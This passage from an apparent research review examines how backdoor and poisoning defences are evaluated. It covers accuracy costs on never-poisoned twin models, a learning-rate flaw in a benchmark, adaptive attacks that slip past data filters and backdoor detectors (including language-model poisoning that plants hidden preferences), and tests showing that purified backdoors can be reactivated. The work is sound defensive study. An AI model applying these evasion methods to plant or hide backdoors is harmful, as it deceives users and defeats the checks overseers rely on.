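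Xu and colleagues measured the general damage by running fine-pruning on ten models with no backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had clean data equal to 1% of the training set, and by 0.28 points when the defender had the whole training set. These losses cover almost the whole range that well-known defence papers report for their own methods, from 0.2 to 3.6 points. Accuracy losses from two papers therefore can't be compared if the defenders had different amounts of clean data.

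The remedy is to run the same defence on a clean model. Abad and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed did not discuss the effect of defences on clean models. They included this test in their own runs with no attack and recommended that every paper do the same. Xu and colleagues checked six papers that introduced the defences and the rating they were studying, and none had reported the test.

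### The never-poisoned twin

In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues pair each poisoned model with its own control. They train two models with the same recipe, random seed and learning-rate schedule, but leave the poison out of one. This is the never-poisoned twin. They then run the same defence on both models, which gives four measurements of clean accuracy:

- P, the poisoned model before the defence
- P′, the poisoned model after the defence
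- T, the twin before the defence
- T′, the twin after the defence.

From these they calculate four differences:

reported cost = P − P′

tare = T − T′

paired contrast = T′ − P′

difference-in-differences = (P − P′) − (T − T′)

The reported cost is the figure given in benchmarks. The tare is the accuracy that a never-poisoned model loses when the defence is applied, named after the container weight that a shopkeeper subtracts to find the weight of the goods. The paired contrast is the gap between the poisoned model and its never-poisoned twin after the defence. The difference-in-differences is the poisoned model's loss of accuracy from the defence minus the twin's, so it is negative if the twin loses more.

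The last two measures differ only by the gap that existed before the defence:

paired contrast = difference-in-differences + (T − P)

If poisoning lowers a model's accuracy and the defence doesn't restore it, that loss counts in the paired contrast but not in the difference-in-differences.

BackdoorBench's software won't run without poison, so most of the twins were trained with ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues accept a twin only if its ASR is below 5%. With the Blended attack, ten images gave the twin an ASR of about 13%, so they used one. They also bypassed the software's check and trained some twins with no poison, which changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

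Comparisons that involve the poisoned model include only runs in which the defence cut the attack success rate to 5% or less and left a working model. Measuring the tare requires neither condition.

### Results for BadNets

The table shows average results for six defences against BadNets on CIFAR-10, from 11 pairs of models. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative cost means accuracy rose. Before any defence, the twins were 2.06 points more accurate than the poisoned models.

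| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Difference-in-differences | Paired contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 2.94 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 3.83 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 | 0.80 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 | 0.76 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 | 0.21 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 | −21.8 |

The poisoned models lost 1.01 points after fine-tuning, but the twins lost only 0.13. Fine-tuning a model that turns out to be clean therefore lowers its score almost not at all, and most of the reported loss occurs only when the model is poisoned.

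SAU, an unlearning method, lowers the accuracy of poisoned models by 1.39 points in the benchmark, but its tare, the loss on models that were never poisoned, is 2.70 points. Removing a backdoor can't explain the second loss, because those models had none. The poisoned models lost less because they started with lower accuracy, and SAU tends to bring models to a similar accuracy wherever they start. The two groups ended only 0.76 points apart.

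I-BAU looks similar, with a reported drop of 3.85 points and a tare of 5.70, but its results varied more between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference-in-differences runs from −3.93 to +0.23, so the drop may not be larger for clean models than for poisoned ones, though it is clearly several points for both.

ABL badly damaged most of the matching models that were never poisoned. Without poison, the quickly learned examples that it targets are ordinary images, so the model unlearns part of its task.

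Neural Cleanse, which is not in the table, repairs a model only if it first detects a trigger. In a separate set of experiments, it did not repair ten of 14 clean twins, which therefore lost nothing. When Xu and colleagues forced it to repair all the clean models, they lost 3.40 points on average, compared with 0.78 for poisoned models. A clean model has no real trigger to find, so the method constructs a large pattern, and unlearning that does more damage than unlearning the small, real trigger in a poisoned model. The harm to a clean model therefore depends mostly on how often the detector raises a false alarm.

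Defenders rarely know whether a model is poisoned, so both costs matter to them. If the probability of a backdoor is p, then:

expected cost = (1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

Fine-pruning has a lower reported cost than fine-tuning but a higher tare. With the figures in the table, their expected costs are equal when p is about 43%, and fine-tuning has the lower expected cost when p is below that. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals among the 28 pairs of defences that they could test on BadNets. They made this comparison after seeing the data, and none of the reversals held up statistically on the two other attacks they checked.

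Subtracting the tare from the reported accuracy loss does not reliably give the loss due to removal. Averaged over seven defences (all but ABL), the reported loss was 2.34 points and the tare 1.98, which leaves 0.36 points, or about 15% of the reported loss. The paired contrast, however, was 2.42 points, more than the whole reported loss. The two results differ because the poisoned models started with lower accuracy, and nobody knows how much accuracy a clean model that started equally low would have lost under the same defence.

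Xu and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the reported accuracy loss comes from removal by weakening clean models in two ways. They trained some with wrong labels on 1% or 3% of the images, and others on only 90% or 75% of the data. The defences reduced accuracy less in the models with wrong labels than in ordinary clean models, but about as much or slightly more in those trained on less data. Removal would account for 64% of the reported loss if poisoning weakens a model as wrong labels do, and −3% if it works like missing data. Both figures are extrapolated from a different set of models, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not identify the share. The tare doesn't have this problem because it is measured directly.

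They also tried the method on a language model with seven billion parameters, in what they call an exploratory check. Two defences lowered the poisoned models' scores on a general-knowledge test by an average of 11.46 points, but the difference-in-differences was only 1.37 points. The poisoned models and their unpoisoned twins had almost the same scores at the start, so most of the loss would have happened without a backdoor. However, the settings were harsh because, in a trial on one pair of models, no setting that caused a smaller loss had removed the backdoor.

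A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't train an exact twin, but can instead use a clean model trained independently with the same recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this substitution caused an average error of between 0.12 and 0.68 points. With errors that small, a tester can detect a tare of two or three points, but not one of 0.13. For less stable defences such as I-BAU, the error was at least 1.58 points, so a tester would need to average several clean models.

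### A learning rate that never falls

The twins also exposed a fault in the benchmark. On WaNet, the attack that warps images slightly, fine-tuning seemed to make poisoned models more accurate. It did the same to the twins, which had no backdoor, so the gain could not have come from removing one.

The cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Training usually starts with large steps and ends with small ones, so that the model can settle. BackdoorBench trains its poisoned models for 100 epochs, and for most attacks the learning rate falls gradually throughout. For three of its 16 attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the rate is set to fall in steps, after epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. Training ends before the first drop takes effect, so the rate never falls. BackdoorBench kept this schedule from the attacks' original code, which trained for 600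 to 1,000 epochs, but shortened the runs.

Models poisoned with these three attacks are therefore undertrained. On the public leaderboard, they have the lowest starting accuracy in 30 of 31 CIFAR comparisons at poisoning rates of 5% or less. Fine-tuning trains them for another 100 epochs on clean images, which raises their accuracy. Anyone given such a model would benefit from this gain, but it comes from finishing the training, not from removing the poison.

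To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the twins' accuracy before any defence, and the average tare of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD over 11 seeds.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twins' accuracy before defence | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, original | never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet, changed | falls | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
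| BadNets, original | falls | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets, changed | never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

The defences reduced the accuracy of clean models when the learning rate fell and raised it when the learning rate didn't fall. This held for both attacks and in 131 of 132 comparisons. The clean models' starting accuracy varied by about three points across the four conditions, but after fine-tuning it varied by only 0.30 points. For fine-tuning, the apparent loss of accuracy therefore depends mostly on how well trained the model was at the start.

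The same reversal appeared with BPP, on CIFAR-100 and with a second network architecture. Xu and colleagues also reproduced it in BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit, by ending its training run before the learning rate fell. None of the four defences they tried there removed the backdoor in any run, yet fine-tuning raised the accuracy of poisoned WaNet models by 8.24 points, which would make it look like an excellent defence if accuracy were the only measure.

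Some of their other predictions failed. They had recorded their predictions in dated files before the runs, but not with an outside registry. At a poisoning rate of 1%, most of the attacks did not work, so they counted all four predictions for that rate as failures. They had also expected the reported loss of accuracy to rise when they increased BadNets poisoning from 5% to 20%, but it fell for all eight defences because the extra poison lowered the starting accuracy. Unlike fine-tuning, I-BAU does not bring models to a fixed level, and its tare on undertrained models was close to zero.

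The fault hardly affects rankings within a single attack. All defences against WaNet start from the same poisoned models, so a low starting accuracy changes every reported loss of accuracy by the same amount, without changing their order. Retraining the models with the corrected schedule can affect defences differently, but when Xu and colleagues did this for eight defences, only three of the 28 pairs changed order when ranked by DER, and none of those pairs had differed reliably before. The fault causes errors when someone compares accuracy losses between attacks, averages over attacks or says that a defence improves on having no defence.

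### How the false gains reached ratings and papers

The DER leaves out these gains because its term max(0, fall in accuracy) is zero whenever accuracy rises. Zhu and colleagues justified this by writing that such increases rarely occur, but in their main results on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM raised accuracy for four of the ten attacks, and by more than six points for two of them.

Xu and colleagues calculated ratings for five defences from the public leaderboard. The formula replaced an accuracy gain with zero in 13 of the 15 cases with the undertrained models, and in none of the 25 cases with well-trained models that had normal starting accuracy. This has little effect on the rating, since a hidden gain of three points would have added only 0.015 to the DER. The greater harm is that a reader who sees only the rating doesn't learn that accuracy rose, which might have prompted someone to check how the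 models were trained.

In two of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, the claim that no accuracy was lost depends on the undertrained models. One is *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a defence called TSBD and reported an average accuracy of 91.70% with it and 91.34% with no defence. Xu and colleagues ran the published code on never-poisoned WaNet twins. TSBD raised the twins' accuracy by 1.11 points with the original schedule but lowered it by 2.59 points with the corrected one. When the undertrained models are left out of Lin and colleagues' average, the overall gain becomes a loss.

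The other paper, on a method called CGD, reported a gain of 3.4% on WaNet. In the same test, CGD raised the twins' accuracy by 2.43 points with the original schedule and lowered it by 0.41 points with the corrected schedule. None of the 48 papers mentioned that the models were undertrained.

This criticism applies only to claims about accuracy, which amount to about a sentence for each method. It also rests on one person's reading and classification of the papers, which nobody else checked. Lin and colleagues reported that TSBD cut the average ASR to 2.18%, and a mistake about how much accuracy the method loses is no reason to doubt that result.

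### A low tare without protection

A defence can have a very low tare because it hardly changes the model, but it may then leave the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning's tare was between 0.11 and 0.24 points on four attacks other than BadNets (Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool). On those attacks, only one of 69 runs of fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD removed the backdoor.

The learning-rate schedule affected protection as well as accuracy. The same three defences removed BadNets in all 33 runs with the original schedule, but in only 15 when the learning rate never fell. Knowing only the names of the attack and the defence would therefore not have been enough to predict the result.

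Xu and colleagues state that their results do not show whether a defence is safe. Their main experiments all used small images and attacks designed without regard to the defence, and they did not test an attacker who shapes the poison so that removing it reduces accuracy more.

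## Attacks designed against the defence

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the attacker prepared the poison as if there would be no defence. A low attack success rate (ASR) in such a test may only mean that the poison had some feature that the defence relies on. An attacker who knew about the defence could have left that feature out.

Ordinary changes in training can weaken an attack, as the benchmark experiments showed. One reason, given by Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, is that the attacker computes the poison on a separate model, trained the way they expect the victim to train. A defence can therefore score well just because attackers didn't expect it, and it loses that advantage once they learn of it.

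An adaptive attack takes the advantage away. The tester plays the attacker, studies the defence and designs the poison to get past it.

### What each side knows

"Adaptive" covers several levels of knowledge, and results at different levels are not comparable.

- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker does not know the defence, but may know a great deal else. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker knows the training data, the model and its training objective.
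- **Knowledge of the recipe.** The attacker also knows the defence and its settings, but not the random elements of training, such as the initial weights. Geiping and colleagues call this a near worst case.
- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker knows everything, including the defended model's parameters.

An attacker with limited knowledge can still defeat a defence. In the 2026 regression study (regression means predicting a number instead of a class), one attack was designed to be inconspicuous in general and was not tailored to any defence. It got past the existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one.

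### Poison that passes the filters

The classic demonstration is by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They studied filters that remove unusual-looking training examples. The attacker wanted to raise the model's error in general, so lost accuracy is the measure of protection here, as with other availability attacks. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The five filters removed examples that were:

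- far from the centre of their class
- far from the centre of their class along the line joining the two class centres
- a poor fit for a model trained on all the data (the loss filter)
- outside the few patterns that account for most of the data
- far from their nearest neighbours.

Koh and colleagues ran five filters, one at a time, and counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage against all of them. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, which was more data than the attacker had added.

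An attacker can place poisoned examples close together so that they make one another look normal, which defeats a filter that searches for isolated points. Against filters where this doesn't work, the attacker can search for the most harmful examples that the filter's rule allows.

With the filters in place, poisoning raised the error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on Enron emails (spam or not) and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews (positive or negative). None of the older attacks tested could evade the filters. An earlier version of the strongest attack, which did not account for the loss filter, raised the error on the emails to only 10%, so a test using that version would have made the filter look fairly good.

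Under attack, the error rose from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish but hardly changed on handwritten ones and sevens. The starting figures are for clean, unfiltered data, so each change also includes any error the filter added by removing good examples. That effect is probably small, since the error on the digits hardly changed.

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. They then tested the attacks when the attacker was wrong about the procedure. The attacks mostly still worked, but when the defender used a different optimiser or loss function, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. They also assumed that nobody reads the data. A poisoned email in this experiment was a list of word counts, which may not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

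### A defender who knows the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (February 2026, later revised) instead gave the defender the unfair advantage. Their attack uses ordinary-looking fine-tuning data to give a language model a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), they asked the model 50 variants of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target.

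They tested 11 defences, all of which act on the data before training. One is a control that removes 10% of the examples at random, so ten are real defences:

- a filter for unusual word frequencies, in a basic and an "oracle" version
- a language model that judges each example, also in both versions
- a language model that paraphrases every answer in the data
- four filters that look for outliers in numerical representations of the text
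- a classifier trained on real examples of the poison.

The basic defender suspects poisoning but does not know the method or the target, while the oracle defender knows both. The oracle word filter compares the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the oracle judge receives a full description of the attack with examples.

Testing an oracle defender is useful because it knows everything about the poison, which no real defender would. If the oracle can't remove the poison, a defender with the same tools and less knowledge is unlikely to succeed. An oracle's success doesn't imply that a real defender would succeed, because it may depend on the extra information. Adaptive attacks apply the same reasoning to the attacker, since a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

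Control models fine-tuned on a clean version of the data almost never named the target, so the preference came from the poison and not from fine-tuning in general. Draganov and colleagues also ran the defences on older attacks, to check that they did not fail against Phantom Transfer simply because they were badly built. Both basic filters caught every example of a backdoor with a conspicuous trigger. The oracle judge caught all the poison in four subtler attacks, while the oracle word filter caught all of it in one and none in another.

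The word filters and judges flagged at most 6% of Phantom Transfer's poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. The table shows the ASR after training two OpenAI models on the defended data.

| Model and target | Random removal | Oracle judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
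| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, which lowered the average from 58% to 51%, but it understates the effect of paraphrasing, which lowered the average to 36%. Even 36% is far too high for safety. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so a ten-point difference in a single row could easily be chance.

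The trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely but left the other three with attack success rates between 34% and 56%. It picked the correct class out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, although Draganov and colleagues describe it as unrealistically strong. Its failure against those three attacks is therefore weak evidence about what a better classifier could do.

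Oracle defences can also help locate the poison. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the same team explain that the judge tests whether the poison lies only in examples related to the target, and paraphrasing tests whether it lies in the exact wording. Neither defence stopped the attack, so neither explanation is enough, and the team say they don't know what the poison is.

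The results also depended heavily on the model being trained. With no defence, the pro-Reagan data produced an ASR of 6% on Gemma-4-12B, 74% on Llama-3.1-8B and 96% on Qwen3-14B. The figures for Catholicism were 38%, 40% and 12% respectively. The controls trained on clean data all had an ASR of zero.

Audits of the finished models sometimes caught the attack. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the models directly, a second language model judged that something was wrong in 100% of evaluations of poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questioning was much less effective on a backdoored version, in which mentions of Reagan trigger a preference for Catholicism.

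The attacker in these experiments is also unusually powerful. The attacker poisoned every training example in the main tests and half of them in the backdoored version. In further experiments, success depended on the share of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples, so an attacker who controls a small part of a large dataset would probably do much worse.

### Detectors and the strength of the backdoor

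An attacker can sometimes get past a defence without designing anything special. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors that decide whether a finished model contains a backdoor. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, while Meta Classifier learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones using statistics of their weights. On 140 models from a standard benchmark, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and Meta Classifier each caught 69%. The detectors correctly cleared between 83% and 100% of the clean models.

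The benchmark's backdoored models were all trained with typical settings. Yan and colleagues planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, at three training intensities. Moderate training used ordinary settings. Conservative training used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and ran for 200 epochs.

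Conservative and aggressive training intensities both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector tested. In the worst case, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

After conservative training, the true trigger works, but the model gives the attacker's answer with less confidence, so a detector that finds the trigger may not recognise it as one. After aggressive training, the model reacts to the exact trigger but not to anything similar, so a search that proceeds by small improvements can't tell when it is getting closer. Aggressive training also moves the weights far from anything in Meta Classifier's training examples.

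The study is small, with one model and two datasets. Its main comparison reports detection rates only for backdoored models, so a detector that flagged every model would have scored 100%. Even so, the attacker only had to change ordinary settings and needed no knowledge of the detectors.

Later work mostly confirms that detection depends on how strongly the model has learned the backdoor. *ConfGuard* (2025) introduces a detector for language models. On one question-answering dataset, its detection rate was low when there was little poison and approached 100% only when 15% of the data was poisoned. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports results from a detector that tries a set of candidate triggers and records the highest ASR. It was run on six small add-ons to a language model, each trained with a different number of poisoned examples. The highest ASR was 2%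 with no poison or five poisoned examples, 28% with 15, 53% with 20, and 100% with 25 or 50.

The add-on with five poisoned examples had no working backdoor, so the detector was right to pass it. A tester who lowers the amount of poison must also measure the ASR, or a failed attack will look like one the detector missed. *HalluProbe* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text. Its detection rate rose and levelled off together with the ASR during training, which suggests that the backdoor never worked for long without the detector catching it.

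An attacker can also train a model to evade detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* evaluates detectors on a language model trained so that its internal activations look alike with and without the trigger. The backdoor worked perfectly, and every rival detector in the comparison did worse on it than on a simple trigger.

### Defences that partly held

Some defences keep part of their effect against an informed attacker. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tests augmentation, which alters the training images at random as the model learns. Mixup blends pairs of images, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and cutout blanks out a patch. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

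The experiments used gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. For the adaptive attack, the poison was prepared on networks trained with the same augmentation as the victim network. The table also includes the stronger setting of DP-SGD, a privacy method that adds noise to each training step.

| Defence | ASR, unaware attacker | ASR, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
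| Standard flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

The unaware attacker has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% against both four-image mixup and MaxUp. The adaptive attacker has an ASR of 55% against four-image mixup and 20% against MaxUp. MaxUp does protect against the adaptive attacker, but it lowers accuracy by six points, contrary to the paper's title. The methods that lowered accuracy by less than a point left the adaptive attacker with an ASR of 60% or more.

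CutMix did better against the adaptive attack than against the basic one. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the basic attack, so the adaptive attack was not the strongest available. The fair figure for CutMix is therefore the higher of the two attack success rates, 75%.

Geiping and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the augmentation study, went further by using adversarial training, in which the defender creates fresh poison throughout training and teaches the model to classify correctly despite it. The adaptive attacker trains a model with the same defence and settings, then uses it to prepare the real poison.

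The attack success rate (ASR) of gradient matching fell from 90% to zero, though again in only 20 trials. The ASR of MetaPoison, another targeted attack, fell from 69.5% to 10%. The ASR of a hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 56% to 25%, which is still a serious risk.

The defence again reduced accuracy. Against Bullseye Polytope, with only the last layer of the network retrained, it lowered the ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 91.97% to 88.64%. A milder version of the defence kept accuracy at 91.24% but left an ASR of 90%. In the same test, a simple filter, Spectral Signatures, reduced the ASR to zero with no loss of accuracy. Geiping and colleagues gave the filter the exact number of poisoned images, and they describe this setting as ideal for filters.

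A more recent defence appears to have completely stopped an attack designed against it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that relies on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. The defence's inventors designed an attack that slows this learning. The attack had an ASR of 99.99% without the defence and 0% with it. Clean accuracy rose from 88.23% to 94.49%, but the starting figure is low for CIFAR-10, so the rise does not show how the defence would affect a model with normal accuracy.

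### Whether the worst case is realistic

A common objection is that no real attacker knows so much. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) reports a language-model defence whose AUROC fell to 42% when the attacker knew a secret that the defence uses. (AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.) The paper calls this scenario unrealistic, because the defender can keep the secret hidden and change it at random. Against another adaptive attack, the AUROC was 99.69%.

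The reply is reasonable if the secret is as easy to change as a password, but not if the defence works only against attackers who haven't read the paper describing it. A fair test would let the attacker know everything except the secret currently in use.

A defence that fails against an attacker with perfect knowledge offers no worst-case guarantee, but it may still stop most of the attackers it meets. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) argue strongly for adaptive tests in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, but accept that less informed attacks also matter for security.

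Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that standard attacks are unrealistic for a different reason: they are too crude. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models and found side effects that might well stop people from using them. Scores on a test of truthfulness changed by between −7.5 and +10 points, and in models with a trigger for complying with harmful requests, many unrelated words often worked as triggers too.

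A defence's failure against crude attacks is still informative, as it is in benchmarks. Hughes and colleagues let the defender inspect the model and know the attacker's goal. Two search methods never found the trigger, and a third found it 42% of the time.

### What counts as a serious test

Mujkanovic and colleagues give the most detailed instructions. They studied graph neural networks, which classify items in a network by their links, and an attacker who adds or removes links. Their procedure, which applies more widely, is roughly this:

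1. Work out how the defence operates and which part of it provides the protection.
2. Try cheap attacks first, such as reusing ones that worked on similar models.
3. Optimise an attack against the defended model itself. For poisoning, this should take the whole training process into account.
4. If part of the defence blocks the optimisation, replace that part with an approximation while designing the attack, then restore the full defence to measure the result.
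5. Choose an objective that rewards actual errors by the model, and tune the attack's settings.

They also tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, reported the strongest attack at each level of effort and compared every result with an undefended model. They broke one defence in about half an hour and another in three days.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorted 49 published defences into categories and selected seven to attack before any experiments were run. Almost none of the original papers had used adaptive attacks. On average, the defences' robustness scores were 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under ordinary ones, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended model when the attack targeted the whole graph. The average includes attacks made after training as well as poisoning. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues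 reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the defences they tested for protecting language models from malicious prompts also failed once the attacker adapted.

Passing even a thorough test does not prove that a defence is safe. An attack shows that at least a certain amount of damage is possible, so it sets only an upper limit on the defence's robustness, and a better attack may lower that limit. Setting a lower limit on robustness requires a mathematical guarantee.

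The upper limit can be far too high, as it was for SVD-GCN, one of the seven defences. Its inventors had tested it with their own adaptive attack, which did some damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed a stronger one that cut the model's accuracy to 24% by changing only 2.5% of the links before training.

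## Tests of whether the implanted behaviour was removed or only hidden

Even the best adaptive attack measures only a finished model's behaviour. A purified (repaired) model may stop responding to the trigger but still retain most of what it learned from the poisoned data.

To answer "dog" whenever an image contains a yellow square, a network needs units that respond to the square and weights that connect those units to the answer "dog". A defence can stop the backdoor by weakening that connection while leaving the units alone. The attack success rate (ASR) then falls to nearly zero, and clean accuracy stays high because ordinary images contain no yellow square and hardly activate those units. Real networks are less tidy, but this simplified account explains how a model can pass both standard measurements and still be only a few training steps away from its old behaviour.

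Clean accuracy does not show whether a backdoor remains. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a language model with a backdoor received further training on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. It reached 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model that started without a backdoor, but the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) would have exposed that backdoor, but detecting a dormant one requires a different test.

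### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained purified models to see how quickly the backdoor came back. They used four attacks: BadNets, Blended, SSBA (a faint pattern that differs from image to image) and LC, a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, the test had four steps:

1. Purify the poisoned model and measure its ASR.
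2. Collect 1,000 training images, nearly all of them clean. Include a few with the trigger and the attacker's label: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC.
3. Train the purified model on these images for five epochs.
4. Measure the ASR again.

They ran the same test on two controls. One was a clean model that had never had a backdoor. The other came from "exact purification", which fine-tunes the poisoned model on images that carry the real trigger and the correct label. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so exact purification is only a standard for comparison.

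The table shows results for ResNet-18 with 5% of the data poisoned, averaged over the four attacks. FST reinitialises the network's final layer and fine-tunes the model. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

| Model | Clean accuracy before retuning | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defence | 94.6% | 99.1% | not tested |
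| Never poisoned | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Before retuning, FST had the highest accuracy and the lowest ASR of the five practical defences, so an ordinary benchmark would have ranked it first. After retuning, the backdoor in the FST-treated model worked almost as well as it had with no defence. Min and colleagues repeated the test with other datasets, architectures and poisoning rates. After retuning, ASR averaged about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, but stayed below 4% for exact purification in every setting.

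A few backdoors did not return after retuning. With 1% of the data poisoned, Blended's ASR against ANP was 0.3% before retuning and 0.8% after. In the same setting, retuning brought the ASR back above 95% for I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF. Retuning could therefore revive a dormant backdoor, so ANP had probably removed this one.

### Distance from the poisoned model

Min and colleagues think that ordinary purification stops too close to the poisoned model. To test this, they blended the weights of the two models in varying proportions:

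blended weights = (1 − t) × poisoned weights + t × purified weights

The purified model's share of the blend is t, which runs from 0 (only the poisoned model) to 1 (only the purified model). With exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until the poisoned model supplied more than 80% of the blend. With the other defences, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% when the poisoned model supplied somewhat more than half. Because this is a smaller change from the purified model, a short period of training can be enough to reactivate the backdoor.

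Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model further away. It trains on clean images and on correctly labelled images with a trigger that BTI-DBF has reconstructed. At each step, it computes the correction at a point slightly closer to the poisoned model, where the backdoor is more active, and applies it to the current weights:

shifted weights = current weights + ρ × (poisoned weights − current weights) ÷ ‖poisoned weights − current weights‖

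new weights = current weights − learning rate × gradient at the shifted weights

The double bars mean the length of the difference, so ρ sets how far back the shift goes. In the setting of the table above, PAM's ASR was 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% after. BTI-DBF also trains on images with a reconstructed trigger, yet its ASR returned to 92.1%, so the improvement seems to come from the shift.

Compared with the poisoned model, PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10, to 92.7%, and by nearly five points on Tiny ImageNet. A larger ρ increases protection but lowers accuracy. Against Blended, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after retuning from 33.29% to 0.30%, and accuracy before retuning fell from 94.03% to 91.99%. Min and colleagues used different values for different attacks, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do, although they also suggest choosing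 ρ by setting a minimum accuracy. They write that the average ASR after retuning stays below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their results for Tiny ImageNet average 7.48%, with 14.26% for SSBA.

The effect of ρ supports the explanation, since the backdoor was harder to restore in models pushed further from the poisoned model. But PAM is built to keep the backdoor inactive near the poisoned model, which is close to what the retuning test measures. An attacker who knew about PAM might find another way to restore the backdoor.

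### Comparing the models' activations

Retuning changes the model before measuring it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, instead compare the internal activity of three models: the poisoned one, the repaired one and a clean one. They first find the units in the poisoned model that react most to the trigger. They then run triggered images through all three models and calculate how similar the activity of those units is, layer by layer. The result is the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC):

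BEC = average over layers of [S(repaired, poisoned) − S(clean, poisoned)] ÷ [S(poisoned, poisoned) − S(clean, poisoned)]

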